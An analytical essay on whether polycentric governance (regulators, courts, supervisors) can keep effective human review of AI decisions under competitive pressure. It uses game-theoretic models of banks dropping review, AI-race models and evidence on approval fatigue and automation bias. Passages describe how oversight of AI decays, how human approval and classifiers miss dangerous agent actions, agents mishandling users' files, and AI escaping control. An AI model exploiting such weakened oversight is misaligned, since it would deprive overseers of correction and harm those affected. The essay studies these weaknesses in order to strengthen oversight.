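# Whether polycentric governance can withstand competitive pressure to delegate to AI

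## What polycentric governance is, and what it would mean for it to withstand the pressure

In polycentric governance, many formally independent bodies make and enforce rules, adjusting to one another within a shared framework of rules. These bodies, called governance centres, include state legislatures, regulators, courts, standards bodies and professional associations. For example, a bank that uses an AI system to screen loan applications may answer to a banking supervisor, a data protection authority and the courts, and to several of each if it lends in several countries.

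If the bank's rivals let software decide in seconds and pay fewer people to check the results, the bank can expect to lose customers or investment by keeping its own checks. This expected loss is competitive pressure to delegate to AI, which means letting an AI system make, or in effect settle, a decision that a person used to make. Governments face similar pressure when their officials fear that another state will move faster.

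The theory of polycentric governance is much older than this problem. It grew out of an argument about American cities.

### Many centres under common rules

Around 1960, most reformers of American metropolitan government thought that big urban areas had too many authorities. Counties, cities, special districts and state and federal agencies overlapped, and reformers wanted to merge them into one large unit, nicknamed Gargantua. *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, 1961) summed up their diagnosis as "too many governments and not enough government", and disagreed with it. The paper argued that overlapping bodies could work as a coherent system to the extent that they took one another into account when competing, contracting and cooperating, and had somewhere to take their conflicts. Whether the bodies in a given city did so had to be established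 by observing them.

Elinor Ostrom, who received the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics, studied polycentric governance in the field. *Polycentricity* (Aligica and Tarko, 2012) recounts how she and her colleagues compared small independent police departments around Indianapolis with the large city department, which served very similar neighbourhoods next door. They extended the work to Chicago and St. Louis, repeated it in Grand Rapids and Nashville, and surveyed citizens in 109 cities. Places with a mix of small, medium and large departments generally outperformed places with only one or two large ones. This seriously damaged the case for consolidation, but it is weaker evidence about competitive pressure, because a careful police department does not normally lose business to a careless neighbouring one.

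Vincent Ostrom's *Polycentricity* (1972) defined the idea more sharply. In a polycentric system, many officials and bodies hold limited and fairly autonomous powers to make, enforce and change legal relationships. None has the final monopoly on legitimate force that a single office holds in a monocentric system. Ostrom also conceded that the 1961 article had neglected an essential element, the general system of rules within which the centres adjust to one another. He took that element from Michael Polanyi, who had used the word "polycentric" in 1951 for the way scientists, traders and judges coordinate without a commander.

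Decentralisation alone does not meet this definition, because a ministry that hands tasks to its regional offices can take them back. Carlisle (2018) points out in *Governing Complexity* that formal independence may not be enough either, because a central government can devolve a task and still control the result through money and reporting duties. A decision-making centre's independence therefore depends on how freely it acts in practice. Federalism comes closer, but a federation may consist only of nested levels, whereas a polycentric system also has bodies that cut across them, such as an agency for a river basin that crosses state lines.

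Polycentric governance also requires common rules or norms. Tarko (2015), in *Polycentric Governance*, describes independent centres acting under common rules or norms that limit free riding and the harm each does to outsiders. *Polycentricity and the Theory of Order* likewise treats polycentric systems as one kind of decentralised system, in which a particular set of rules makes the centres functionally interdependent. If every firm and state set its own AI policy without any common rules or norms, the result would therefore not be polycentric governance.

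Tarko reserves the term "polycentric" for orders that are productive, and *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues, 2023) notes that scholars disagree about whether the definition should include effective coordination. If the definition includes it, no polycentric system can fail, because a failing system no longer counts as polycentric. The definition at the start of this section leaves success out, so whether a polycentric system succeeds remains an open question.

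### When the theory expects it to work

Vincent Ostrom did not think that many centres always perform well. He listed three conditions for efficient performance:

- Units of government match the scale of the effects they deal with.
- They develop cooperative arrangements for joint tasks that benefit them all.
- Other decision-making arrangements exist for settling the conflicts among them.

Smog is the standard example of a mismatch in scale. Pasadena could not control its smog because too much of southern California's air and traffic lay outside the city limits. A state that wants to supervise an AI model trained elsewhere and sold everywhere is in a similar position.

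He added the proviso that no single set of decision makers may gain dominance over all the decision-making structures. His example was the city boss of the late nineteenth century, who left courts, councils and elections formally in place but gained control of the people who ran them. This made a polycentric system monocentric without changing its constitution. Bosses captured several cities and some states, but never the whole country, because it had too many separate centres to capture. The boss was a political entrepreneur who ran an organisation and did not need to be the government. A private company could therefore also break the proviso in principle, if enough centres came to depend on it.

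The 1972 paper also says that for such a system to keep going without a commander, people need incentives to set up new centres, enforce the general rules, and revise those rules when they stop working. The incentive to enforce is the most exposed to competitive pressure, because a centre that enforces the rules alone may drive business to its neighbours.

Carlisle's dissertation contains the most systematic later list, in a model that he and his adviser Rebecca Gruby published in 2019. The model defines polycentric systems by two attributes: they have multiple, overlapping decision-making centres with some autonomy, and these centres take account of one another through cooperation, competition, conflict and conflict resolution. Seven enabling conditions link these attributes to the advantages scholars claim for polycentric systems.

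| Enabling condition | Advantage it most directly supports |
|---|---|
| Centres use diverse rules and strategies | Adaptation, fit to the problem, lower risk through redundancy |
| Centres exist at different levels and across jurisdictions | Fit, lower risk through redundancy |
| A centre's authority covers the whole extent of the problem | Fit |
| Generally applicable rules and norms structure behaviour | Adaptation |
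| Centres take part in links or forums for deliberation and learning | Adaptation, fit |
| Mechanisms for accountability exist | Adaptation |
| Formal and informal means of resolving conflict exist | Adaptation |

In the model, a centre makes norms or rules with considerable independence. Centres can include professional associations that can strike off their members, and private groups such as the "harbor gangs" of Maine lobster fishers, who enforce unwritten rules about who may fish. Those who only advise, fund or lend expertise play a supporting role and are not centres, so an outside laboratory that tests AI models and publishes warnings doesn't qualify.

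Carlisle developed the model for fisheries, forests and rivers, does not claim that it suits other settings, and says that a system with all seven conditions may still perform badly. Applying the model to AI is an extrapolation, but it is useful as a list of possible weaknesses to check for.

### How well researchers have tested it

There are many studies of polycentric governance, but they don't build on each other much. Baldwin and colleagues collected 302 articles on the subject and kept the 179 that were empirical and peer-reviewed. They then closely read the 112 that examined polycentric governance itself instead of using it as a frame or a slogan. Only 33 stated explicit hypotheses or propositions. Most of the 179 covered two years or less, and the most common subjects were water and climate.

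The findings are mixed. Nearly a dozen studies found that polycentric arrangements allowed experimentation and learning, and several found that they coped better with shocks, though usually only if the centres had effective ways to coordinate. At least a dozen associated them with more resources spent on coordination, at least eight with weak accountability, and at least four with vulnerability to manipulation by powerful actors. No study directly tested the claim that successful adjustments accumulate into a stock of solutions over the long run.

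These counts are not rates of success and failure. The reviewers suspect selection bias, because researchers pick cases that interest them and highlight some features over others. Many papers were also vague about what they were measuring, and the reviewers had to give up a planned comparison of variables across cases. The review does establish that both good and bad outcomes occur, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which a given system will produce.

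The short time spans matter most here, because competitive pressure weakens safeguards gradually, and a two-year study can easily miss a decline that takes ten. The few long studies suggest that systems change considerably. In one comparison of two lobster fisheries, Maine let fishers modify the rules in response to results, while Nova Scotia had weaker feedback of this kind and its governance declined. Systems can also decay from within. SESYNC, an American centre for socio-environmental research, describes how governance of the Great Barrier Reef has deteriorated from a high point around 2005.

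### Delegation to AI at three levels

Suppose a bank refuses a self-employed plumber a loan to replace her van. At one bank, a loan officer reads her file alongside a risk score from an AI system and decides. At another, the AI system decides, but an officer can veto any refusal before the letter goes out. At a third, the system decides and the letter goes out automatically, without anyone looking at the file.

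She gets the same letter each time, and the bank's own description may not tell her much either. If the officer in the first bank has to clear 240 files in an eight-hour day, he has two minutes for each. He may still sign every decision, but the score determines most of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes control with a person "in the loop" as the strongest kind and the slowest, and says it degrades into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Monitoring from a step further back has its own weakness, since the monitor needs some signal that separates a bad action from a merely unusual one.

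Skilled people are not immune. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study of 40 clinicians who looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Of the errors they made with AI assistance, 45.5 per cent were attributable to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation too readily. (That is a share of the errors, not of all the diagnoses.)

Effective human review requires a person with the time, information, authority and incentive to change the outcome, so a person's presence alone settles little. Philosophers and designers have reached similar lists of requirements. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses a list of four: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, self-control (which an exhausted reviewer lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. An officer at the bank who has the power to override the score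 still has a good reason not to use it if their manager ranks staff by files cleared per hour.

European law already contains much of this. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, to be designed so that people can understand their limits, disregard or override their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. But *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* predicts that until late 2027, if anything determines whether the human fallback is real, it will be contracts.

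Several groups can also review the same system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a system that screens applicants and may transcribe some of them less accurately than others. The person handling an application can ignore the AI's evaluation and judge the applicant independently. A second group monitors the whole system and can switch the evaluation off. A compliance team can also switch it off and can propose fixes for unfairness. For the plumber's loan, a bank could stop reviewing each file but keep a team that studies patterns in refusals. That team might catch a fault that no single officer would notice, though probably after many people had been refused loans.

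Known remedies for rubber-stamping include making reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's, asking them to give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of their agreements. Nearly all of these take time, which rivals save by dropping review.

### Many overseers and many competitors

Writers on AI often recommend polycentric governance because it spreads responsibility. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) would divide oversight among developers, the organisations that deploy AI, regulators and the public, so that it never rests on "a single fragile layer". *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) credits overlapping centres with "resilience through redundancy". These arguments support having many overseers, but they do not carry over to having many competitors.

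Carlisle quotes an example from Elinor Ostrom about fisheries along a coast, in which any new policy has a one in ten chance of failing. With a single authority, the whole coast fails one time in ten. With three independent authorities, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand, but the chance that at least one fails rises from 10 per cent to about 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³). That is a good trade for fisheries, provided that a collapse in one area doesn't spread to the others.

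With AI in place of the fish, more centres can mean more safety or less, depending on whether they oversee AI or compete with one another. If any one of three overseers can block a dangerous use, harm gets through only when all three miss it, and each extra overseer helps as long as their mistakes are independent. If three firms are competing and a single reckless one can do the harm, each extra firm adds risk and may also add pressure on the others.

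The word "polycentric" can be confusing because Polanyi applied it to markets as well as to courts. Vincent Ostrom insisted that "a polycentric political system is not a market". He thought rivalry among public bodies could do harm as well as good, and that their cooperation could turn into collusion at the taxpayer's expense. In practice, many bodies are both overseers and competitors. A government that regulates AI companies may also depend on them for its own operations, for investment and for tax revenue.

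Competition can sometimes do the work of oversight, if the people whom a centre governs are able to leave. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, model groups that share a fixed cost κ and hand their decisions to a self-interested leader. The leader can exploit a member for a gain of d per round. Members are locked in for L rounds, after which an exploited member notices and leaves with probability α. The game continues after each round with probability δ. The threat of departure keeps the leader honest only while the group size m satisfies

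m(m − 1) ≤ ακδᴸ / (d(1 − δᴸ)).

In a larger group, the leader loses less when any one member leaves, so the threat of leaving is weaker. With κ = 12, d = 1, α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the largest group that stays honest has seven members if the lock-in lasts one round and three if it lasts five.

The same paper also reports simulations with 30 AI agents, in which competing centres kept forming but went through cycles of concentration, exploitation, exit and regrouping. The model covers only this one mechanism, and audits or legal penalties could support larger groups. Still, it suggests that rivalry between centres will protect people least when leaving is slow or when they cannot tell that anything has gone wrong. The plumber, for example, can try another bank, but she may never learn that she had to because of a faulty score.

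### A test for withstanding the pressure

A polycentric system withstands competitive pressure if consequential decisions still get effective human review, or if the centres restore that review before the damage becomes irreversible.

"Consequential" decisions are those that seriously affect someone's livelihood, health, liberty or safety, and those by AI developers that could affect very large numbers of people. This excludes most of what AI does. For example, nobody needs to review every choice a spam filter makes.

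Whether review "survives" can be partly measured. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that organisations give control away one delegation at a time, until nobody is in a position to refuse. They want to see a named person with authority to decide, and evidence that the power to stop the system has been used or tested under independent observation. They consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge the most telling measure. That number needs careful interpretation, because if a bank's officers never overturn a refusal, the officers may be idle or the system may be excellent. Planting some files with known errors among the real ones would help to tell which.

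The clause about restoring review allows for a system that fails for a while and recovers, and how long it has to recover depends on the decision. A bank that discovers a faulty score can reopen a year of refusals and compensate people, though not fully if the plumber has lost her business in the meantime. Where a decision cannot be reversed, Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that meaningful control exists only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand, and a review restored afterwards does not help those already harmed. They propose that AI developers publish both how long a system takes to build and how long it takes to check. A similar comparison for governance would set the time the centres take to notice and repair a lost safeguard against the time the damage takes to become permanent.

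The test applies whether or not people decide better than machines. In some tasks people probably decide worse, and someone who cares only about accuracy could reasonably want less review there. A single authority could also pass the test, so it does not favour having many centres. Because time limits and incentives differ so much between uses, the same centres could pass for consumer loans and fail for the training of frontier models.

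## How competition rewards removing human review

Suppose five banks offer similar loans, and at each bank an officer reviews every refusal that the AI system recommends. Review saves each bank an amount v by preventing fines, compensation claims and refusals of good customers, and costs it an amount c in salaries and delay. A bank with no rivals would keep review as long as v was at least c.

Rivals add a third quantity, b(k), which is the business advantage of dropping review once k rivals have dropped it. It measures the competitive pressure on a bank, which grows as more of its rivals speed up. So a bank keeps review only if

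v − c ≥ b(k).

Let v = 3, c = 2 and b(k) = 0.5k, in millions of euros a year. Without competition, review is worth 1 to each bank. If no rival has dropped review, a bank loses no business by keeping it. If all four rivals have, keeping review loses the bank 2 in business, which is more than review is worth, so it drops review as well. Everyone keeping review and everyone dropping it are both stable, because no bank gains by changing course alone. A bank does better by dropping review once more than two rivals have. Two industries with the same technology and costs could therefore settle into opposite practices, depending on what a few firms do early on.

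Now let c = 4, and suppose each bank without review imposes a harm of 0.5 on each of the other four, perhaps by damaging public trust in automated lending. Review costs each bank 1 more than it saves, so every bank drops it, whatever the others do. The harm from other banks doesn't affect the decision, since a bank suffers it either way. Each bank ends up at −2, when it would have been at −1 if all five had kept review.

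The table gives one bank's result for each choice.

| Rivals without review (k) | First game: keep | First game: drop | Second game: keep | Second game: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 | −4 | −1.5 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | −5 | −2 |

The example assumes that the first bank to drop review wins no customers from the others. If it won more than 1, banks would drop review in the first game too.

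A governance centre needs wider authority in the second game than in the first. In the first, a supervisor with authority over only three of the five banks could keep review in place at all five, because neither of the other two would ever face more than one rival without review. In the second, both banks outside the supervisor's authority drop review, and the three inside end up at −3 each, against −0.5 for the two outside. Those three would have a strong reason to lobby against the rule or to leave.

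### Why better AI pushes industries towards the second game

Better AI tends to raise c. If an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools) produces ten times as much work, checking it to the same depth takes ten times as many hours, and the work is delayed until the review is done. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy on the gap between the cost of automating a task, which falls with computing power and accumulated data, and the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and has much less room to fall. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check fall into what they call a runaway risk zone, where a firm profits from deploying unverified systems while other people carry part of the risk. They note that a person could check the output of the first popular uses of AI, such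 as chat, images and short pieces of code, in seconds. Longer tasks with higher stakes can't be checked that quickly.

The value of an hour of human review tends to fall, partly for a good reason. A more accurate AI system makes fewer mistakes, so reviewers have fewer to catch. But reviewers may also get worse at the job. People mostly learn to judge work by first doing simpler versions of it, and Catalini and colleagues argue that firms that automate entry-level jobs are cutting off their future supply of competent reviewers. No single firm has much incentive to fix this, since a trained reviewer can leave for a rival.

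The third quantity, b(k), probably rises, because the gap between a reviewed decision and an unreviewed one widens as the machine gets faster.

This doesn't settle whether dropping review is a mistake, because better AI may also reduce the harm to others. In the second game, the banks as a group lose by dropping review only if each does more than 0.25 of harm to each of the others. Below that, they gain by dropping it, though the table doesn't count harm to people outside the banks, such as the plumber who is refused a loan. The worrying case is therefore one where AI gets good enough that review is no longer profitable for the firm, but the remaining errors still do serious damage to other people. Catalini and colleagues expect this case to be common, but their argument is theoretical, and tools that make checking cheaper would weaken it.

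Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, point out that for high-consequence tasks, the cost of rigorous monitoring may make a human worker cheaper than an AI agent. A hospital that had to pay for proper checking of an AI system might leave the task with its staff. But this cost only discourages delegation by firms that have to pay it, and a rival that skips the monitoring can still save money by using the agent.

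### Models of the race between AI developers

Economists have studied how companies building advanced AI make a related choice about safety work in general. The forerunner of this research is a short model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a capability level and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. All teams mind losing to the same degree, called enmity (e). At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

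If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

s = μ/(en),

or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Here μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent. Halving the enmity among the five brings it down to 60 per cent.

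*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, develops the idea much further with a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Spending more on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, but leaves less for reducing the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe. The model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that a catastrophe hits every firm, whichever one caused it.

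If the industry's total resources stay fixed and more firms share them, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical market size, the firms' expected payoff from reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, but they race anyway. Dziuda's explanation, in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), is that staying out doesn't protect a firm from a catastrophe that another firm causes, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI. Below the same critical size, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra on safety, but above that size it increases the risk.

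Credible commitments can help. If one firm can convince its rivals that it will go slower and spend more on safety, their best response is to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. But credibility is a demanding standard for the public pledges AI companies have made.

The paper is about the trade-off between speed and safety, and doesn't specifically address human review. A company could race towards AGI while carefully reviewing what its products do for customers, or develop AGI cautiously without reviewing them. The model applies to review to the extent that review is a safeguard that uses staff and money that could otherwise go towards speed.

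I would not put much weight on the finding that more firms mean more danger, because one of the same economists got the opposite result from a model that is in one way closer to delegation. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player chooses how much its AI may do independently. Looser limits make the AI more competitive but also more likely to cause a catastrophe for everyone. All players end up with the same limits. Having no limits is always a stable outcome, and otherwise the most reckless player's preferences determine how strict the limits can be. But with more players, a small loosening is less likely to decide who wins, so players are less tempted to loosen their limits. Polborn's equilibrium condition implies that two players is the worst number whenever the prize for winning is worth less than the loss from a catastrophe.

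The models also differ on whether knowing more about capabilities makes a race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams choose only once, this knowledge usually increases the danger because the leading team learns how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) lets two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder in this model, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival can respond. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, racing and restraint are both possible when it is intermediate, and only restraint survives when it is high (among strategies that depend on the current state of the race). This suggests that competition doesn't always lead to racing, though the result relies on both firms seeing the danger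 accurately.

There is little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race game in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised a player's private risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Both preregistered predictions failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference, and neither did a player's general attitude to risk.

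Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice after a rival made one, and the odds nearly doubled in the fullest statistical models. Falling behind also seemed to matter, though less reliably. This fits the idea that the temptation to drop a safeguard grows as rivals drop it, but the analysis was exploratory. Every pair faced the same competitive rules, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without a rival.

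### How much people already let agents do alone

The best measurements come from software development, where agents were adopted first and leave detailed logs. The AI company Anthropic sells a coding agent, Claude Code, which until recently asked the user by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, compared with over 40 per cent for people with around 750 sessions. The agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the top 0.1 per cent) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

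However, the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Some had evidently switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. Across Anthropic's wider business traffic, 73 per cent of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. An AI model made these classifications, and "involved in some way" is a much weaker standard than effective human review. Human involvement was also lower on complex tasks (67 per cent) than on the simplest ones (87 per cent), though one would want roughly the opposite.

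By August 2026 Anthropic had stopped making manual approval the default on most of its plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with approvals switched off. An automated classifier now checks each action and blocks those it classes as dangerous. Among business customers, users of this mode proposed about 25 per cent more code changes. That is the closest thing to a measurement of b in the review game, although its adopters may have been more productive to begin with. It also measures only extra output, and nobody has shown how much of that output turns into business taken from rivals.

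In open-source projects, the next checkpoint is the review that someone normally does before merging a proposed change, called a pull request, into the program. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests written by agents in popular projects. About 61 per cent had no recorded review. Most of the others were reviewed only by other agents, and by the paper's counts a person left a recorded review on only about 16 per cent of the total. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a record, so the true share reviewed by people is higher. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of merged changes written jointly by a person and an AI got no review or comment from anyone else, while changes written by AI alone got more attention. Developers may be treating the human co-author as the reviewer.

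The decline in human review has not been steady. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of projects that merged every agent-written change without review fell from 34 per cent in May 2025 to 13 per cent in February 2026. Where projects did skip review, they skipped it for 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests but only 25 per cent of bug fixes, so they seem to have focused review on riskier changes. Open-source maintainers have to live with bad code for years, and many aren't competing to release a product first.

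Much less is known outside software. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, note that most studies of health, law and finance ask people about their intentions or their use of AI, but don't observe whether they rely on it in consequential decisions.

### Review usually decays before anyone removes it

Anthropic's practical argument for its change was that approval prompts weren't achieving much. Users approved 97 per cent of them. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so to test whether people would catch a dangerous one, the company paid 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 per cent of these commands, and the automated classifier blocked 89 per cent. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.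 The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, but the gap between the testers and the classifier is still very large.

The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. People evidently do exercise judgement when a question is worth thinking about and their answer can still change the outcome. Some of Anthropic's customers now let agents work overnight and have engineers review the finished changes in the morning.

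Other evidence on approval prompts supports the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge, for example by showing a short command that would run a hidden script. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how companies that sell agents responded to a US government consultation. Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, while Microsoft wanted only high-impact or uncertain actions to go to a person.

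Experts in other fields also defer to machines. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. A real product would probably make fewer mistakes, so these figures don't carry over directly to hospitals. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, and that AI explanations don't reliably help.

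But people don't always defer to AI. In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, doctors saw real patients whom a chatbot had already assessed, and their notes were statistically indistinguishable from those of doctors without the chatbot. Sometimes deferring would have been the better choice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* discusses a 2024 trial with 50 physicians in which those who could consult an AI model scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and those who couldn't scored 74. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. When a human reviewer overrides a better model, v is negative.

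None of these doctors or testers were under competitive pressure in the experiments, so review can decay without it. Competition makes this worse by increasing the amount of work to review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result oversight saturation, in which agents produce more than people can follow, and reviewers tire, trust the output too much, and eventually lose the skill to judge it. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails.

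Competitive pressure also changes the review game. Suppose a bank under pressure halves the time an officer has for each file. The officer catches fewer errors, and v falls. At the next budget round, somebody correctly points out that review costs more than it saves, and the bank drops it. Each step looks reasonable, but the cut in time did the damage, and it was probably never discussed as a safety decision. Steps like these are the starting point for arguments about gradual disempowerment, the worry that people lose influence through many small handovers to AI.

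### When liability, insurance and trust make review pay

Self-interest will lead many firms to keep review if mistakes are expensive enough for them. Liability is the most direct way to make them so. In the second game, a bank without review does 0.5 of harm to each of four others, or 2 in total. If the law made the bank pay for all of this harm, v would rise from 3 to 5. With c = 4, keeping review would then bring the bank a net gain of 1, and the industry would be back in the first game.

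But the first game also has a bad stable outcome. If all five banks have dropped review, a bank that restores it gains 1 but loses 2 in business, so none does. v would have to reach 6 to bring review back without coordination, which means the expected penalty would have to be one and a half times the harm. Full compensation can therefore protect review if the rule takes effect while the industry still has it, but may not be enough to bring it back later.

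Liability works best when victims can tell that they were harmed, trace the harm to a firm and collect from it. Car crashes meet these conditions fairly well. But the plumber can't sue if she never learns that she lost the loan because of a faulty score. When the harm is very large, victims can't collect in full because a firm can't lose more than it owns, and after a catastrophe there may be nobody left to sue. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan models the race between the United States and China and finds that the prospect of a shared ruin doesn't affect either side's decision, because the rival could cause it anyway. A large enough private liability would restore the value of waiting, but no court could impose one on either state.

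The effect of liability on human review also depends on what the law counts as a defence. If a bank can escape liability by showing that an officer signed each refusal, it will pay officers to sign, whether or not their review prevents bad outcomes. If the bank is liable for bad outcomes regardless of who signed, it will use the cheapest way to prevent them, which might be a second AI system. This kind of liability preserves human review only where people are good at preventing bad outcomes.

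Catalini and colleagues are more optimistic about markets. They expect some firms to compete on trust by selling results with a promise to cover the losses if the AI gets it wrong. Whoever insures or guarantees the results then has a reason to demand proper checks. This seems plausible where failures are mostly independent and frequent enough for insurers to price the risk. It's less plausible for rare disasters, or when thousands of customers use the same model and would all claim at once. Customers can also reward careful review with their trust, but only if they can distinguish it from cursory review.

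### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists call the first game a stag hunt, after hunters who do best by catching a stag together but settle for rabbits if they don't trust one another to show up. They call the second a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the argument over the AI race is about which of the two games the race resembles.

Advocates of racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this reasoning. It argues that racing increases several risks, that its benefits may be smaller than advocates think, and that it makes the opponent more likely to race.

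*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely doom must be before neither side wants to break a mutual pause. Let winning have a value of W, doom a value of −D, and mutual restraint a value of zero. If the other side has stopped, the expected value of building alone is (1 − p)W − pD, where p is the probability that the AI escapes control and causes doom. This is negative once p exceeds W/(W + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. A commenter objected that a leader who hopes advanced AI will greatly extend their own life might value winning much more than these ratios imply, which would raise the threshold.

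*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses in more detail how two states decide whether to pause work on superintelligence, assuming that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the states think losing control would be bad enough, both pause. If they think it matters less than losing to the rival, both race, and this is most likely when the two are nearly level. Between these extremes, there are cases where each would pause if it trusted the other to do so. In other cases, the state that is ahead pauses and the one behind races to take advantage. Only some of the cases in which both race are prisoner's dilemmas.

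These arguments are convincing for dangers that the decision-maker would share, but much weaker for everyday delegation. If a bank wrongly refuses the plumber, she loses her van, and if a firm stops reviewing its hiring software's decisions, applicants may lose out on jobs. Where the harm falls mostly on other people and the law doesn't make the decision-maker bear it, the prisoner's dilemma is the better description. Whether it is also the better description for frontier developers depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much they would mind one compared with losing the race.

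An agreement to pause would be easier to keep if the race were a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, but the race still would not be safe, because racing is a stable outcome in both. Rivals in a stag hunt have no reason to break a mutual pause as long as each can verify that the other is observing it. In a prisoner's dilemma they are tempted to break it even then, so someone has to change the payoffs.

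## How governance centres check one another, and when their checks fail together

In a polycentric system, regulators, courts, auditors and other governance centres can change what a firm gains or loses by keeping human review. The usual argument for having several centres is that one may catch what another has missed. This adds less protection if they tend to miss the same things.

Suppose n centres examine the lending system that refused the plumber her loan. Each misses a particular fault with probability q, and any centre that spots it can make the bank fix it. If their mistakes are independent, the fault gets past all of them with probability

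qⁿ.

If each of four centres independently has a 20 per cent chance of missing the fault (q = 0.2), there is a 0.16 per cent chance that all four miss it.

But the centres may all be relying on the same test report. Suppose that with probability r they share one blind spot, in which case they all catch the fault or all miss it. The probability that it gets past everyone is then

rq + (1 − r)qⁿ.

With r = 0.3, all four centres miss the fault about 6 per cent of the time, nearly 40 times as often as four independent centres would. This is called common-cause failure, in which several checks fail together because they share a source of error.

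| Number of centres | All miss it, r = 0 | All miss it, r = 0.1 | All miss it, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 2.1% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 2.0% | 6.0% |

Adding centres shrinks only the second term of the formula, so the risk never falls below rq. With r = 0.3, going from four centres to ten lowers the risk by about 0.1 percentage points, whereas halving r lowers it by three points. The risk is also lower with two independent centres than with ten that often share a blind spot.

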